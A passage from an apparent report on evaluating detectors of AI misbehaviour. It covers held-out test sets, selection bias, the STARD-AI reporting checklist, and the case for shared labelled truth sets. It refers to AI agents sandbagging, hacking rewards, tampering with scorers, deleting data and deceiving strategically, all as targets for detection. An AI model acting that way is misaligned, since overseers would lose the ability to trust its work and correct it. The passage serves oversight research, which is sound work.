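The final comparison needs runs that nobody used to write the prompts, train the detectors or choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, on 100 hacks. If the versions' errors were independent, the best one would appear to catch about 87% of the hacks. Real versions of one detector make similar errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would still favour the team that tried the most versions. The hidden test set in the Aletheia's Quest contest mattered because it guarded against this inflation.

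Choosing the test cases can cause the same bias as choosing the detector. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses OpenAI's intervention tests to compare the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size. Beam's developers sampled 30 responses to each problem with the intervention and 30 without. They used some responses to select problems on which the intervention had an effect, and others to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would have favoured problems where the effect looked large by chance.

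METR's unpublished runs could serve as held-out cases for other teams. METR would have to run each detector itself or send the transcripts to the detector's developer, but any transcripts it sent would no longer be held out.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical researchers also have checklists for studies that don't share a truth set. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. The extended checklist has 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that uses the guideline.

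Many of the items concern problems that recur in AI detector studies. The list below paraphrases some of them from a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, with a case from AI research for each:

| What a study should report | Where it would help |
|---|---|
| who labelled the cases, and their experience | one author alone labelled the 200 responses that Erez and colleagues used to check GPT-5.2 |
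| whether the labellers could see the test's results | *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed them the judge's verdict |
| whether the team fixed the threshold in advance | Gao did, and the probe then caught none of 38 cases |
| how the team handled indeterminate results | Transluce marked some verdicts as tough calls |
| whether the base rate matches the intended use | AutoMonitor-Bench has 50% misbehaviour by design |
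| a table of the test's results against the labels | TRACE's macro F1 hides the two error rates |
| confidence intervals | five TRACE examples per type can't support a precise sensitivity |

A checklist makes it easier to see why two studies disagree, but two teams could complete every item and still have results that nobody can compare. STARD-AI includes an item on how a study compares measures of accuracy, but it doesn't require the same cases or a paired test. It also works only if researchers cooperate. The completed copy has no entry for the intended sample size, the analysis of errors, or the availability of data and code. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* adds that STARD-AI's length may put researchers off and that AI may change faster than the checklist.

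A short reporting checklist would cover most of what readers need to compare detectors of AI misbehaviour across studies. It would include the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each behaviour class, the definition and source of the labels, what the detector could see, how the tester chose the threshold, and which models produced the runs.

### Whether to share imperfect truth sets now

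One position is that researchers should adopt a few common truth sets now, despite their faults. The MIT-BIH arrhythmia database had label errors too, and people found them because so many groups used the same heartbeats. Label errors also affect the ranking of detectors less than their measured performance. If the errors are unrelated to either detector's scores, they pull both AUROCs towards 0.5 by the same factor, and the better detector stays ahead. When groups use separate private tests, developers cannot tell whether a new detector improves on an old one.

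However, a detector can score well on a shared test without detecting the misbehaviour. For example, a classifier trained on MALT could top a sandbagging leaderboard just by recognising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output. Label errors can also distort the comparison when an LLM judge assigns the labels, because detectors that make the same mistakes as the judge get higher scores than they should.

Heart-rhythm research gives some support to this worry, even though its labels are good. Testers usually calculate a beat detector's sensitivity over 30 minutes, but Daluwatte, Vicente and colleagues point out that false heart-rate alarms come from errors within about ten seconds. Ten missed beats spread over half an hour do little harm, whereas ten in a row could set off an alarm for a slow heart, yet the standard score is the same in both cases. AAMI describes results from its databases as "uncertain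 indicators of performance in clinical settings" and sets no pass mark.

The case for sharing a set of labelled runs between studies is strongest for behaviours that code or logs can confirm, such as tampering with a scorer or deleting data. Errors in those labels are easier to find and correct, and a detector has fewer ways to score well without recognising the behaviour. The set would still need new runs as new models appear, with some kept private, and benign runs from the same models and tasks as the runs with misbehaviour. For strategic deception, researchers can't yet agree which examples are positive, so a common leaderboard would mostly rank detectors by how well they reproduce one team's definition.
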